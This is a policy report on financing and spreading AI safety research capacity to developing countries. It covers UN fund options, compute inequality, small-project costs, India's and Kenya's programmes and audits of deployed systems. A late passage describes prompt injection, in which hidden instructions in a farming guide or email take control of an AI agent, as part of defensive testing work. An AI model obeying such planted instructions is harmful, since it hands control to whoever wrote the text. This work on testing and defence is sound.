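| Digital-asset contributions | Cryptocurrency exchanges donate a small share of transactions | Weak, because income would follow a volatile market |
| Development-bank loans | Banks lend alongside the fund's grants | Weak, because open research earns nothing to repay a loan |
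| AI development bonds | Investors pay now, and donors repay them over many years | Good for laboratories and compute |
| Debt swaps | A creditor cancels debt, and the debtor spends the same amount on AI capacity | Possible for a national testing centre |
| Investment in local companies | Grants reduce the risk for private investors | Weak, except for companies that sell testing services |
| Payment by results | The fund pays when a country reaches agreed targets | Useful for training people, risky for research findings |

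Payment by results has a strong record in health. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which links its grants to agreed targets, has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. A research fund would need to choose its targets very carefully. It could safely pay for training ten evaluators or completing a test in Hausa, but the amount should not depend on whether the test finds a model safe or dangerous.

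The transaction contribution could raise the most, but the Secretary-General's comparison with the airline ticket charge for Unitaid, a global health agency, is too favourable. That charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year. Passengers who buy a ticket in a participating country have to pay it, whereas the technology platforms would be free to stop contributing. To raise $1 billion, companies would also have to apply the contribution to $2 trillion of transactions at the highest suggested rate, 0.05%, or $10 trillion at the lowest, 0.01%.

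The Secretary-General suggested that the fund start with $1–3 billion and run for a limited time. Donors, UN agencies and representatives of the recipient countries would sit on its steering committee, and independent technical panels would assess the projects. Each contribution and decision would be public. A separate body would help other funders coordinate, and a third scheme would match countries with donated computing time, training or data.

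In February 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, set the target at $3 billion. Anews reported that at the summit in New Delhi he described this as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. That is true only of companies with revenue above $300 billion, but the sum is still small for the industry, at about 0.4% of the four American companies' planned capital spending for 2026.

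No donor appears to have announced a pledge since then. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks the governments' request, lists the report's submission as its only milestone and marks it complete. Any pledge would need checking, because the Secretary-General warned that funders often announce money for AI capacity without saying where it will come from. His list of recent initiatives includes a planned $60 billion fund for Africa.

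### How much could reach safety research?

The Global Fund for AI would pay for skills, compute, data, models, national AI strategies and international cooperation, but it has no budget line for research on frontier AI safety. Some of its spending would still help such research, since a team that tests a model's safeguards in Wolof needs computing power, good language data and trained staff. However, a government could use the same computers to run a crop-disease app, and might reasonably give that priority.

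The UN counts 92 countries as especially vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small island states. If the fund raised the full $3 billion and divided it equally among them, each would receive about $33 million. A country that set aside 5% of that for testing AI systems would have about $1.6 million, or about $400,000 a year over four years, which might pay for a handful of researchers and some rented compute. If the fund raised only the lower starting figure of $1 billion, the same share would be about $135,000 a year.

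The fund would also concentrate on countries with the least AI capacity. Countries with stronger universities, where a safety group could start work sooner, would mostly get help with coordination and donated services. This is fair for a development fund, since richer countries can find money elsewhere, but it is a poor match for a research network that needs experienced partners quickly.

Donors could reserve part of the fund for safety research from the start, rather than leave the decision to each recipient. Two per cent of $3 billion is $60 million, more than the Alignment Project's entire first round. A separate panel of scientists could award the money, and teams in several countries could apply together. But the UN has promised to follow the priorities of recipient countries, and their governments may see a reserved share for safety as a condition imposed by rich countries. A voluntary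 supplement would be easier to defend, because it would not reduce the money for anything else.

Foundations could pay for such a supplement. During the UN General Assembly in September 2026, the Emirates Foundation and the UAE's envoy for philanthropy hosted more than 60 leaders from government, business and charities, including Bill Gates. They launched a white paper that urges philanthropists to fund independent evaluation, local-language data and technical skills, according to Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind*. At the end of the meeting, two foundations agreed to explore ways of helping communities use AI responsibly.

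## How unequal is research capacity across regions, and why does it matter?

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and all other countries together have 10%. Safety research is probably less unequal, because many tests need little computing power. For those tests, a shortage of trained people with secure jobs is likely the bigger obstacle. The case for spreading the research more widely is strong for some kinds of work, such as tests in local languages, and weak for others, such as tests of unreleased models.

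### Compute

The 75% figure comes from the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which dates it to 2025. It measures computing power rather than the number of clusters, so one very large site can count for more than dozens of small ones. The panel took it from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, who collected public information on about 500 systems up to early 2025.

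Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though they believe the split between countries is broadly representative. The figures are a better guide to who can build frontier models than to who can test them, because the dataset excludes any system that had less than 1% of the leading system's performance when it started up. In March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 AI chips. A new cluster therefore needed about 2,000 similar chips to be included, but a safety team can do useful work with eight or sixteen.

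More recent data fill only part of the gap. Epoch AI's newer database of data centres covered an estimated 46% of global AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a likely range of 30% to 79%, according to its *Methodology*. Most of the database's entries are American, so it is poorly suited to updating the country shares.

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, at the University of Oxford, studied where customers can rent AI chips, which is closer to what a researcher needs to know. They counted the "regions", or groups of large, connected data centres, of nine cloud companies. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions had AI chips. These were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had chips suitable for training models. Brazil was the only country in South America with AI chips in these companies' regions, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

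The study counted 26 such regions in the United States and 22 in China, while the UN panel's figures show the United States with five times as much computing power as China. The two results are compatible because, as OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains, the method records which types of chip a region offers but not how many. The study also leaves out smaller local providers, so an African country without a region on the list may still have some AI chips.

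An earlier study, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), called countries with none of this cloud hardware "Compute Deserts". The term suits a government that wants control over its own AI systems, but it overstates the problem for a safety researcher. A team in Accra can rent chips in Frankfurt over the internet, and a delay of a fraction of a second makes no difference to a test that runs overnight. But the team needs a reliable connection, a way to pay in foreign currency and permission to send its data abroad.

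A data centre within a country's borders may not give local researchers much access to computing power. American companies operate 48% of the data-centre projects outside the United States, weighted by investment, according to *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, a review of 775 projects. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Universities everywhere mostly have to rent computing power from companies. In a dataset compiled by Pilz and colleagues, the public sector's share of computing power fell from about 60% in 2019 to below 20% in 2025.

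### People, institutions and languages

The number of trained people is harder to measure, and there appears to be no reliable count of AI safety researchers by country. The spread of applications to the Alignment Project gives a rough idea of interest, but many applicants may have been new to the field.

Data on institutions are better, although they mostly describe government plans. In 2024, 59% of UN member states had no national AI strategy, and the share was 84% among the least developed countries, according to the United Nations report on financing AI capacity, A/79/966. The UN panel reports that 118 countries, most of them developing, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Having a strategy does not mean a country can test models, and a good university group can work without one. Membership of the Network is a more direct measure of testing capacity, and Kenya is its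 only member from the developing world.

A model trained on little Hausa may follow its safety rules less reliably in Hausa, and the same shortage of data may leave evaluators without Hausa test questions to check this. The UN panel cites an estimate that more than 1,000 of the world's 7,000 languages now have the social, digital and data foundations for AI systems to include them properly. A few years of funding could produce usable tests for those languages, but for most of the others someone would first have to collect recordings and texts.

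### The five tiers of AI maturity

A/79/966 combines these kinds of capacity in a scale with five tiers.

| Tier | Typical capacity |
|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Unreliable internet and electricity, little compute, very few experts and usually no AI strategy |
| 1, "AI experimenters" | Basic compute at universities or in government, a small pool of AI professionals and a few pilot projects |
| 2, "AI ready" | A national data centre or similar mid-sized cluster, stronger university courses, some start-ups and national datasets of uneven quality |
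| 3, "AI-enabled" | National computing platforms, advanced cloud services, stable electricity, a skilled workforce and strong universities |
| 4, "AI developers" | Home-grown foundation models, large domestic compute and world-class research institutions |

The tiers do not cover safety research, so matching them to research tasks requires judgement. Researchers in a tier 1 country could run existing safety tests. The software is often free, and if a company hosts the model, they only have to send it questions and score the answers. Even in tier 0, one trained group with a good internet connection could do this, although the work might end if one member resigned.

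Designing new tests suits tier 2 better. The team has to decide what danger to measure, write the questions, try them on several models and check whether the scores are meaningful. That takes experienced supervisors and several years of steady work. But teams at any tier can do part of the job, because a Telugu speaker who knows how local fraudsters operate can write a realistic test question without a computer cluster.

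Studying the internals of the largest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, would usually require tier 3. Llama-3.1 405B, the model in the Network's pilot, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each. A common type of AI chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 11 chips. In practice it needs 16, because such chips usually come in servers of eight. The researchers also need engineers who can keep the servers running together and record what happens inside the model. A tier 2 university could do similar work on a model with 8 billion weights, which fits on one chip, but might miss behaviour that appears only in larger models.

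None of the three tasks requires tier 4, since a country can study frontier models without building them. The tiers also describe whole countries, but research depends on particular teams, so one well-equipped institute in a tier 1 country may do more than an average university in a tier 3 country.

### What a small project costs

Suppose a lecturer in Nigeria has a small university grant of 3 million naira, worth $2,000 at 1,500 naira to the dollar. The table compares this grant with the compute bills for four projects, the first three of which are based on the Network's tests. The grant and exchange rate are assumptions, as are the prices of $1 per million tokens for a hosted model and $2.50 an hour for a rented chip.

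| Project | Compute used | Bill | Share of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat safety test in Hausa | 699 prompts to each of two models, 1,000 tokens per exchange | $1.40 | 0.07% |
| Test of agents for fraud and data leaks in Hausa | 156 tasks for each of two models, 50,000 tokens per task | $16 | 0.8% |
| Hacking test | 119 puzzles, ten attempts each, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, one model | up to $2,975 | up to 149% |
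| Study of a 405-billion-weight model's internals | 16 chips for 200 hours | $8,000 | 400% |

The lecturer could run the chat test for less than $1.50 in computing. The main cost is paying people to judge the answers. If a Hausa speaker takes five minutes on each of the 1,398 answers, the work takes about 117 hours. At $5 an hour, that comes to more than $580, over 400 times the cost of the computing. For this kind of research, money for annotators would help far more than donated chips.

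Running the hacking test on one model could use up the whole grant, and a frontier model with a higher price per token could cost several times that. The actual bill might be much lower, because many attempts would stop before the limit, but a careful lecturer would need enough money to cover the maximum before starting. A grant of $20,000 would pay for all four projects and leave about $9,000 for everything else.

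Exchange rates add a risk that a researcher in London does not face. Before Nigeria let its currency float in June 2023, the official rate was about 460 naira to the dollar, and the same 3 million naira would have bought about $6,500 of computing. A donor can remove that risk by paying in dollars or paying the cloud company directly.

### How the gap sustains itself

Most small research groups cannot afford to buy chips. The hardware for xAI's Colossus supercomputer cost an estimated $7 billion, or about $35,000 per chip including the surrounding equipment. At that price, an eight-chip server would cost $280,000, and a university buying only one would probably pay more, even before import duty. The cost of the leading systems has roughly doubled every year, which makes frontier training even harder to afford but matters less to a team that rents a few chips by the hour.

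Electricity would cost much less than the server itself. Colossus used about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so the eight-chip server would use about 12 kilowatts. Running it all year at an assumed $0.15 per kilowatt-hour would cost about $16,000. Power cuts are a bigger problem, because each one can destroy hours of work and damage equipment. A university can install batteries and a generator, but that leaves less money for researchers.

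The same computing bill is harder to pay on a low salary. If a researcher in Dhaka earns $10,000 a year and one in London earns $80,000 (both figures are invented), the $8,000 study of a model's internals costs almost ten months of the first salary and about five weeks of the second. The researcher in Dhaka also has good reason to take a job in London. ITPro describes this loss of skilled developers as one of the dangers of the compute divide. If the researcher who leaves was the only one able to supervise doctoral students in the subject, the next good student will probably go abroad too.

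Scientists who emigrate can still contribute to research at home. A Bangladeshi scientist in London may co-author papers with former colleagues, review their grant proposals or return with new skills. A/79/966 suggests encouraging such links and offering graduates incentives to stay. But if lecturers in Dhaka have no paid time for research, the emigrant may have nobody to work with.

Visa restrictions limit researchers' chances to meet collaborators. In 2019 Canada initially refused entry to more than a dozen African researchers who planned to attend NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, in Vancouver. Researchers who miss such a conference can still read the papers, but may not meet a future co-author or employer. Organisers can help by changing the location. ICLR, another leading AI conference, was held in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2023.

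Donors' rules can exclude the groups that most need support. The Alignment Project, for example, pays in arrears. A rich university can lend its researchers the money for six months, but many universities in poor countries cannot, so their researchers either stay out of the competition or join as junior partners of an institution that can.

These causes reinforce one another. A group without compute cannot run the small trial that would make its grant application convincing. Without a grant, it cannot offer its best graduate a job, and when that graduate emigrates, the next application is even weaker. Solving one problem at a time may achieve little, because donated chips go unused without staff to maintain them, and newly trained researchers leave if there are no jobs.

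Private investors are unlikely to break this cycle in the poorest countries. According to A/79/966, the expected returns in tiers 0 and 1 are often too low for the risk. It recommends that these countries start with a small amount of local compute, add cloud services, and pay for both from taxes, philanthropy or aid. Renting first makes particular sense for safety research, since a team can stop paying for chips when a project ends and spend the money on people. However, the cloud company can raise its prices or withdraw the service.

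### The case for spreading the research

Some failures are easier for local researchers to find. The United Nations panel reports that models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English. Its example is an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile-money services and local languages. An evaluator in California could translate an English test about credit-card fraud into Kiswahili and still miss the scam, because many of the intended victims pay by phone.

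The size of the effect is uncertain. In the Network's chatbot tests, safeguards were usually only slightly weaker outside English. That difference is enough to make English-only testing unreliable, but it does not show that safeguards fail badly in every other language. Kiswahili was the only African language tested, so the results are weak evidence about Hausa, Amharic or Wolof.

A large institute can test AI systems in many languages without leaving its own country by recruiting native speakers who live there, as Canada's did for Cantonese. It will find it harder to obtain knowledge that goes out of date after people emigrate, such as which government website criminals are currently imitating or what a new law permits. The case for local research is therefore stronger for tests that depend on current local conditions than for tests that require only the language.

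A second team can also catch the first team's mistakes, as happened with Singapore's maths score in the Network's pilot. But all three teams in the pilot came from rich countries, and two teams in the same city could have caught the same mistake.

Research capacity in more regions can make politically awkward results easier to publish. British and American institutes may both hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses an American company whose cooperation they need. A Brazilian university with its own funding and an open-weight model has less to lose. It would still have to test the model well enough for others to believe the result, so the benefit depends on the team's quality as well as its location.

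The argument from legitimacy is that people who bear a risk should, in principle, have some say in how others measure it, and that in practice a government may ignore a warning from scientists it had no part in choosing. The dispute over who should nominate the UN panel's experts and the founding of WAICO both show a demand for influence, but they do not show that a government would trust an unwelcome result more if its own scientists had helped to produce it. There seems to be no direct test of that claim.

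### The case for concentrating it

Researchers who work in the same building can share engineers, correct one another's errors and start new projects quickly. Those working alone in different countries each need their own computing account, ethics review and administrator. Ho and colleagues had a similar concern about moving safety researchers away from AI developers.

This objection is plausible, but nobody seems to have compared how much useful safety research a dollar buys in different places. The concentration of the Alignment Project's grants in eight countries is not conclusive evidence, because its rules may have held back good applicants elsewhere. Costs also vary by task. Judging 1,398 answers in Hausa is probably cheaper and more accurate in Kano than in San Francisco, while a study that needs 16 chips and three experienced engineers may be cheaper where such a team already exists.

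The location of the developers is a firmer reason to concentrate some of the work. According to the UN panel, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in all other countries combined. Companies share unreleased models with a few trusted evaluators, and security concerns will probably keep the most dangerous ones within a small group. A new centre in Nairobi would probably not get early access to such a model, even if its staff were excellent.

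This matters much less once a model is public. Anyone with an account can send questions to a hosted model, and researchers anywhere can study the internals of an open-weight one if they can afford the chips. Open models lag behind the best closed ones, so findings from them will sometimes come too late to prevent harm. Those findings can still show how a type of failure works and how to test for it.

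A sensible funder would divide the work by task. A few well-equipped teams could keep running pre-release tests and studying the very largest models, and could host visiting researchers from other countries. Local groups would run tests involving local fraud, medical advice and language, and universities in several regions could repeat important findings. Not every country needs its own institute. The UN panel suggests regional safety institutes as well as national ones, and a centre in Dakar might serve several French-speaking countries that could not each support a full team.

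Local groups would need the power to propose test questions as well as translate them. If a team in London writes every question and pays researchers in Nairobi only to translate them into Kiswahili, the test may still leave out mobile-money scams.

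## What has been tried to build capacity in developing countries?

Governments in developing countries have mostly begun with projects, memberships and agreements rather than working institutes. India had selected 13 safety projects by July 2026, but a minister told parliament that month that the institute meant to coordinate such work "is being established". Kenya joined the Network without an institute of its own. A group of mostly African researchers has proposed an institute for the whole continent, but the proposal has no budget. Auditors who have worked in Latin America, Africa and Asia object that new institutes of this kind study the wrong systems.

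### India's institute

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025, along with more than 18,000 AI chips for Indian users. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the institute would use a "hub and spoke" model, with universities and companies taking on projects for a central office.

IndiaAI, the division of the IT ministry that runs the programme, invited partners to apply in May 2025. Universities, research bodies, start-ups, larger companies and government agencies were eligible. Each partner would set up a "cell", and the central office would divide the work among the cells by expertise. The institute's mandate is to develop tests and tools, write guidelines suited to India, train people and prepare the country for the next generation of AI. The mandate covers both new systems and those already in use.

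This design lets a researcher in Jodhpur take part without moving to Delhi, and the government does not have to build a laboratory. But it needs a capable central office to make sure that cells in Madras and Mandi can compare their results. It is unclear whether that office exists yet. The 2025 invitation described the institute as established, and New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described it in March as already at work. *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026) reports that the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, gave parliament the more cautious account in July. Perhaps the projects started before the institute had its own office and staff. None of these accounts gives the number of employees.

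In October 2025 IndiaAI chose five projects from more than 400 proposals, according to Sakshi Post's *IndiaAI selects 5 projects to advance safe and trusted AI in country*. That is an acceptance rate of about 1%, compared with 7% for the Alignment Project. The Indian Institutes of Technology in Jodhpur and Madras are working on ways to detect deepfakes, and the one in Mandi is working with a state forensic service to study faked recordings and signatures. Other projects are looking for gender bias in language models that advise farmers, or building tools that attack a model to find its weaknesses.

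Goel's *Govt to support 20 indigenous sovereign AI models under IndiaAI Mission* put the total at 13 projects in July 2026 and listed their subjects but not their findings. Most of the subjects, such as privacy, bias and deepfakes, concern harms from AI already in use. The attack tools could also help researchers who study frontier models.

Only 0.2% of the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget of about ₹10,300 crore ($1.25 billion) is for safety. In December 2024 the government told parliament that the whole "Safe and Trusted AI" part of the mission would get ₹20.46 crore, or roughly $2.5 million. If the 13 projects shared this equally and the institute got nothing, each would have about $190,000. Computing accounts for over 40% of the budget, according to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), and more than 85% of the computing subsidies so far have gone to developers of Indian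 generative models.

Approved money can also take years to arrive. The table combines the Takshashila Institution's budget figures with ministers' replies to parliament, including those reported by Mukherjee in *Centre releases less than a fourth of AI CoE funds*.

| Programme | Approved | Progress by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | about ₹10,300 crore over five years | about ₹1,820 crore spent or budgeted for the first three years |
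| Three AI centres for farming, health and cities | ₹990 crore over five years | ₹233 crore released |
| AI centre for education | ₹500 crore | ₹43 crore released |
| Data and AI labs at technical colleges | 543 labs | 27 open, 188 under way |

India is training people in AI on a much larger scale. The mission has awarded 686 fellowships, and 2.6 million people have completed its introductory course. These figures cover AI in general and count participants, so they do not show how many fellows chose safety research or where they work now. The new college labs teach students to annotate data, which could help prepare people to judge answers in safety tests. In the earlier example of a Hausa safety test, paying people to do this cost far more than computing.

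### Kenya and South-East Asia

Kenya's special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo, represented the country when the Network first met. In August 2025, neither Kenya nor any other African country had a dedicated AI safety institute, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. Some did have other safety activity, however. Of the 41 African countries in a survey called the Global Index on Responsible AI, 11 showed activity on safety, accuracy or reliability. Only Kenya had evidence of all three kinds that the survey looked for: government policies, government actions and work by outside groups.

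The survey set a low bar, because a government could score by calling for safety research in a policy document, as Kenya had done. Its data also end in November 2023, a year before the Network's first meeting.

The joint tests are the clearest product of Kenya's membership so far. They gave Kenyan testers experience with other institutes' software and some influence over the methods. But members apparently cover their own costs, so Kenya has to fund any test that the others do not want.

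The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) backed a regional AI Safety Network in 2025, while Malaysia was its chair. Singapore already has an AI safety institute and could train its neighbours' staff, which would be cheaper than starting from nothing in each country. But an agreement among governments does not by itself provide staff, money or tests, so it is safer to treat the network as an announcement, and not as research capacity, until it publishes some work.

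### Courses and fellowships

Several small organisations train people directly. The ILINA Program in Nairobi gives fellowships to young African researchers and publishes research. In a 2024 article for ILINA, Chege asked whether the African Union's AI strategy contained concrete safety proposals or was mostly hype. AI Safety South Africa, in Cape Town, runs introductory courses and supports research projects. AI Safety Asia works with officials and policy specialists.

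The Canadian and British governments pay for a much larger programme, Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D), through Canada's International Development Research Centre. AI4D funds university laboratories, scholarships and policy research. Safety is only one of its subjects, so its total budget is a poor measure of how much safety research it supports. Encouragingly, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* has 25 authors, four of whom work at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana, which has received Canadian support for its responsible AI laboratory. Another was on the Canadian centre's staff.

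The number of people who finish an AI safety course is a poor measure of what it achieved, because applicants are already interested in the subject and some would have entered the field without help. A training group with more good applicants than places could measure the course's effect by allocating places by lottery and following everyone for two years. Suppose that 60 people qualify for 30 places, and that 12 of those who got a place later work in AI safety, compared with 6 of those who did not. Even if the course had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. If three groups of 60 gave the same result, that probability would fall to about one in 300.

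Choosing participants by lottery costs little, though organisers may reasonably prefer to teach the 30 strongest applicants. They would also need to record where people end up, since some graduates will emigrate.

### The proposed African institute

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes a single institute for the continent. It would test AI models developed in Africa, study risks in the region and help governments and regulators respond to them. It would partner with universities and civil society groups, and local teams could work on particular problems, such as the use of fake news to manipulate voters. The institute would also seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models and promote African priorities in international debates.

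The last two tasks need people with different skills. An engineer who can measure whether a model helps with a cyberattack may be a poor diplomat, and a small institute might have to choose which kind of person to hire first. The proposal describes a "well-resourced" body and suggests companies and non-profits as sources of investment. However, it does not specify a budget, staff size, host country or donor, so a government could endorse it without committing anything.

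The planned safety tests in more than 25 African languages could start before the institute exists. Translating the Network's 699 prompts and judging the answers from two models would cost about $1,750 per language, or about $44,000 for 25 languages. This assumes that local speakers earn $5 an hour, as in the Hausa example, that each prompt takes ten minutes to translate, and that two people spend five minutes each judging every answer. Local experts would also be needed to write new questions, for example about mobile-money fraud, which would cost extra.

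The plan also includes a continent-wide system to detect deepfakes and organised disinformation on social media, messaging services and radio. This would be far more expensive, and governments could use it against their opponents. In the proposal's own examples, activists in Zimbabwe and Uganda fear that their governments will use facial recognition against critics, and Nigeria's government asked Twitter for access that would let it delete posts. Limiting the system to public posts and keeping it away from security agencies would reduce the risk, but the system would then miss rumours that spread in private chats.

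The final proposal is an annual African Union forum on AI safety for all 55 member states, with a mandate of at least ten years. It could publish a yearly report on incidents and negotiate with technology companies on behalf of many countries. The union already called for an annual conference in its 2024 AI strategy, so the forum has more political support than the institute does.

### Should systems already in use come first?

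*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) argues that safety institutes are wrong to focus on what future models might do while AI systems already in use in developing countries go unexamined. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 independent audits and assessments, published over ten years, of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and South-East Asia. They found no full audit in sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia or the Caribbean. Yet researchers have identified 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

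Their strongest example is a Latin American government's system for identifying children at risk. It draws on 280 pieces of information, such as school and criminal records, in a dataset covering 3.9 million children. The developers reported a score of 0.94, meaning that, given one random child who will enter a protection programme away from the family and one who will not, the model ranks the first as higher risk 94% of the time. Only about 3 children in 1,000 enter such a programme, and despite the high score, the model missed 27% of them at the threshold that triggers alerts.

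If those rates applied to the entire dataset, about 11,700 children would enter such a programme. The system flags the 5% of children with the highest scores, or 195,000. It would identify about 8,500 of the 11,700 and miss about 3,200. Only about one in 23 flagged children would enter the programme, although some of the others might still need help.

The audit also found that the model was predicting the wrong outcome. Its developers had tried several measures of harm and chose entry into a protection programme because the model could predict it best. The model could therefore easily miss abused children who never came to the agency's attention. The training data included no 16- or 17-year-olds, but the system scored them anyway. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it.

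In 2021, the Inter-American Development Bank published a second audit, of Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be getting worse. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 68% of its warnings about men were correct, compared with 39% of those about women, a fault that testing a frontier model in London would not have revealed.

These examples make a good case for auditing public systems, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard overstate their case when they say that harm from systems now in use falls outside the mandate of every institution created in the recent wave. India's institute has a mandate that covers such systems, and most of its projects concern present harms. The proposed African institute would also test local models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also wrongly credit the *International AI Safety Report* to the Network.

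They also have an interest in the outcome. The article discloses that Galdon Clavell founded Eticas, which carried out the audits, and is president of an international association of auditors. If funders made audits compulsory, organisations like hers would get more work. This does not make the faults they found less real, but a count of audits by a body with no stake in the result would be more convincing.

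Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the shortage of audits is mainly a funding problem, because people will acquire the skills once someone pays for the work. Their record partly supports this. From 2022 to 2026, Eticas and Germany's development agency assessed 13 systems in Africa and Asia, including a landslide warning system in Rwanda and a tool that estimates coffee yields in Uganda. The assessments were small and cheap, and each found something the developers could improve. But an experienced European organisation led them, so they don't show that local teams could do this work without training. Funding also does not guarantee access. Amnesty International tried to audit an Indian state's system for matching people's records, but could not finish because it was denied access.

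One practical proposal is for donors to fund independent audits of the AI systems they pay for in developing countries. By the proposal's estimate, donors give $350–600 million a year for AI in these countries, and about a dozen institutions control most of it. Each institution could require an audit, include the cost in the grant and specify in the contract that the findings will be public. One per cent of the total would provide $3.5–6 million a year for audits.

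### Why frontier risks still matter

Participants at Bletchley said that frontier models can harm countries that did not build them. The World Internet Conference adds that one country's rules cannot contain these risks. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is an example of a risk that crosses borders, since researchers in Nairobi and Jakarta download models from the same site as researchers in California.

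Some of the figures used to argue for preparing now support it only weakly. The World Internet Conference cites 11,079 cyber incidents that the EU's cybersecurity agency recorded in a year, but only 322 of them, or 3%, affected several EU countries. The total also includes attacks in which AI played no part. The argument depends more on how quickly models are improving than on past counts of incidents.

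Many developing countries have a third set of priorities. Danish, who works at the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries in Geneva, sets them out in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (2026). He wants the UN panel to study who gains and loses from AI, how poorer countries can get access to the most capable models, and why so many separate bodies now discuss AI governance. He also wants it to estimate the value of the data that AI companies take from developing countries. On this view, being shut out of frontier AI is itself a harm. At the UN dialogue in July 2026, India's junior foreign minister said that countries in the Global South must close their capacity gaps before they can take a meaningful part in AI governance, according to Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026).

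A small centre could work on both present and future risks, because many of the skills are the same. Eticas assessed a chatbot that gives farming advice in Kenya and India, and found no structured defence against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a text take control of an AI system. The Network tested agents for the same weakness. A team in Nairobi that learns to plant such instructions in a farming guide could later test whether a frontier agent follows instructions hidden in an email. Both jobs require people who can write realistic questions in Kiswahili, check a machine judge's verdicts and keep good records.

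Other audits and safety tests have less in common. Auditing a child-welfare system requires confidential government records and a lawyer who understands privacy law, while testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon requires a secure site and specialists in biology or chemistry. A new centre would do better to start with the skills that both kinds of work need and apply them to a system that people nearby already use. Its early results would be useful to a local ministry even if no developer gave it access to an unreleased model.

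### Ten years of African genomics

Health research has a longer record of building capacity. In 2010 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Wellcome, a British foundation, launched Human Heredity and Health in Africa (H3Africa) to study how genes and environment affect disease in African populations. They spent about $176 million over a decade. The grants went directly to African institutions, and African scientists led the projects. In many earlier studies, African researchers had mainly collected samples for laboratories abroad.

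The programme also paid for H3ABioNet, a bioinformatics network based at the University of Cape Town. Its first three-month introductory course, in 2016, enrolled 364 people in 20 classrooms across ten countries. Teachers recorded their lectures in advance so that classrooms could download them and watch without a stable connection. Students then asked the teachers questions by video. An AI safety course could use this method almost unchanged.

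Enrolment figures do not show how many students finished or were still doing research in Africa five years later. NIH and Wellcome did not choose groups by lottery, so it is also hard to say how many would have built up their laboratories without the programme. But H3Africa paid for research projects as well as courses, which gave some of its trainees a reason to stay. Fellows on a short AI safety programme with no job at the end have less reason to stay.

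Funding for H3Africa ended in 2022, as planned, because the NIH fund behind it supports projects for no more than ten years. Some groups found work in a newer NIH programme on data science for health, but they had to fit its aims. The stores of biological samples that H3Africa had set up in Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda still needed staff and electricity. The institutions had ten years' notice to look for other funding, but no guarantee that they would find it.

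Another programme, DELTAS Africa, shows the risk of relying on one administrator. Wellcome and the British government launched it in 2015 to train African health researchers, and the African Academy of Sciences ran it from Nairobi. In 2021 the funders moved it to a new organisation, the Science for Africa Foundation. The training programmes were based at universities and research institutes in several countries, which helped them survive the change.

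AI safety funders could copy the direct grants and the long commitment to institutions, but a ten-year research plan would make little sense. A doctoral student who spends four years on one model may finish long after the developer has withdrawn it. A funder could instead guarantee salaries for five years and let the team choose new projects every six months.

H3Africa's rules for sharing data would need a similar change for AI research. They gave the scientists who collected the data time to publish before others could use it, which protected small teams from faster rivals abroad. A year's head start is reasonable for blood samples, which can stay useful for decades, but AI models may change within that year. A group in Kano that writes a new Hausa test might need a head start of only three months.

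## What keeps the research independent of those who pay for it?

Honest researchers with good methods can still produce a slanted body of research if the people who pay them have a stake in the results. The best measurements of this effect come from medicine, where studies sponsored by drug or device makers report favourable results about 27% more often than other studies. In AI, researchers' ties to companies are common and seem to be associated with different choices of topic, but the main studies that count those ties do not test whether they change the findings. A global network would need more than one safeguard. The most promising combination is a fund whose donors cannot choose the projects, a contract that lets researchers publish whatever they find, and a second team with different funders to repeat the most important tests.

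### How honest research becomes biased

A funder can influence which questions researchers ask. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Coca-Cola, which funds research on how inactivity contributes to obesity. Such studies can be sound and useful, but they draw attention away from sugar. An AI developer could similarly pay for many studies of how criminals misuse chatbots and few of how its own training choices make misuse easy.

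The choice of method can also bias results. Twitter studied whether fact-checking notes written by users reduce the spread of false posts, but it measured sharing only after a note had appeared. Most of the sharing had already happened by then, so the notes looked more effective than they were.

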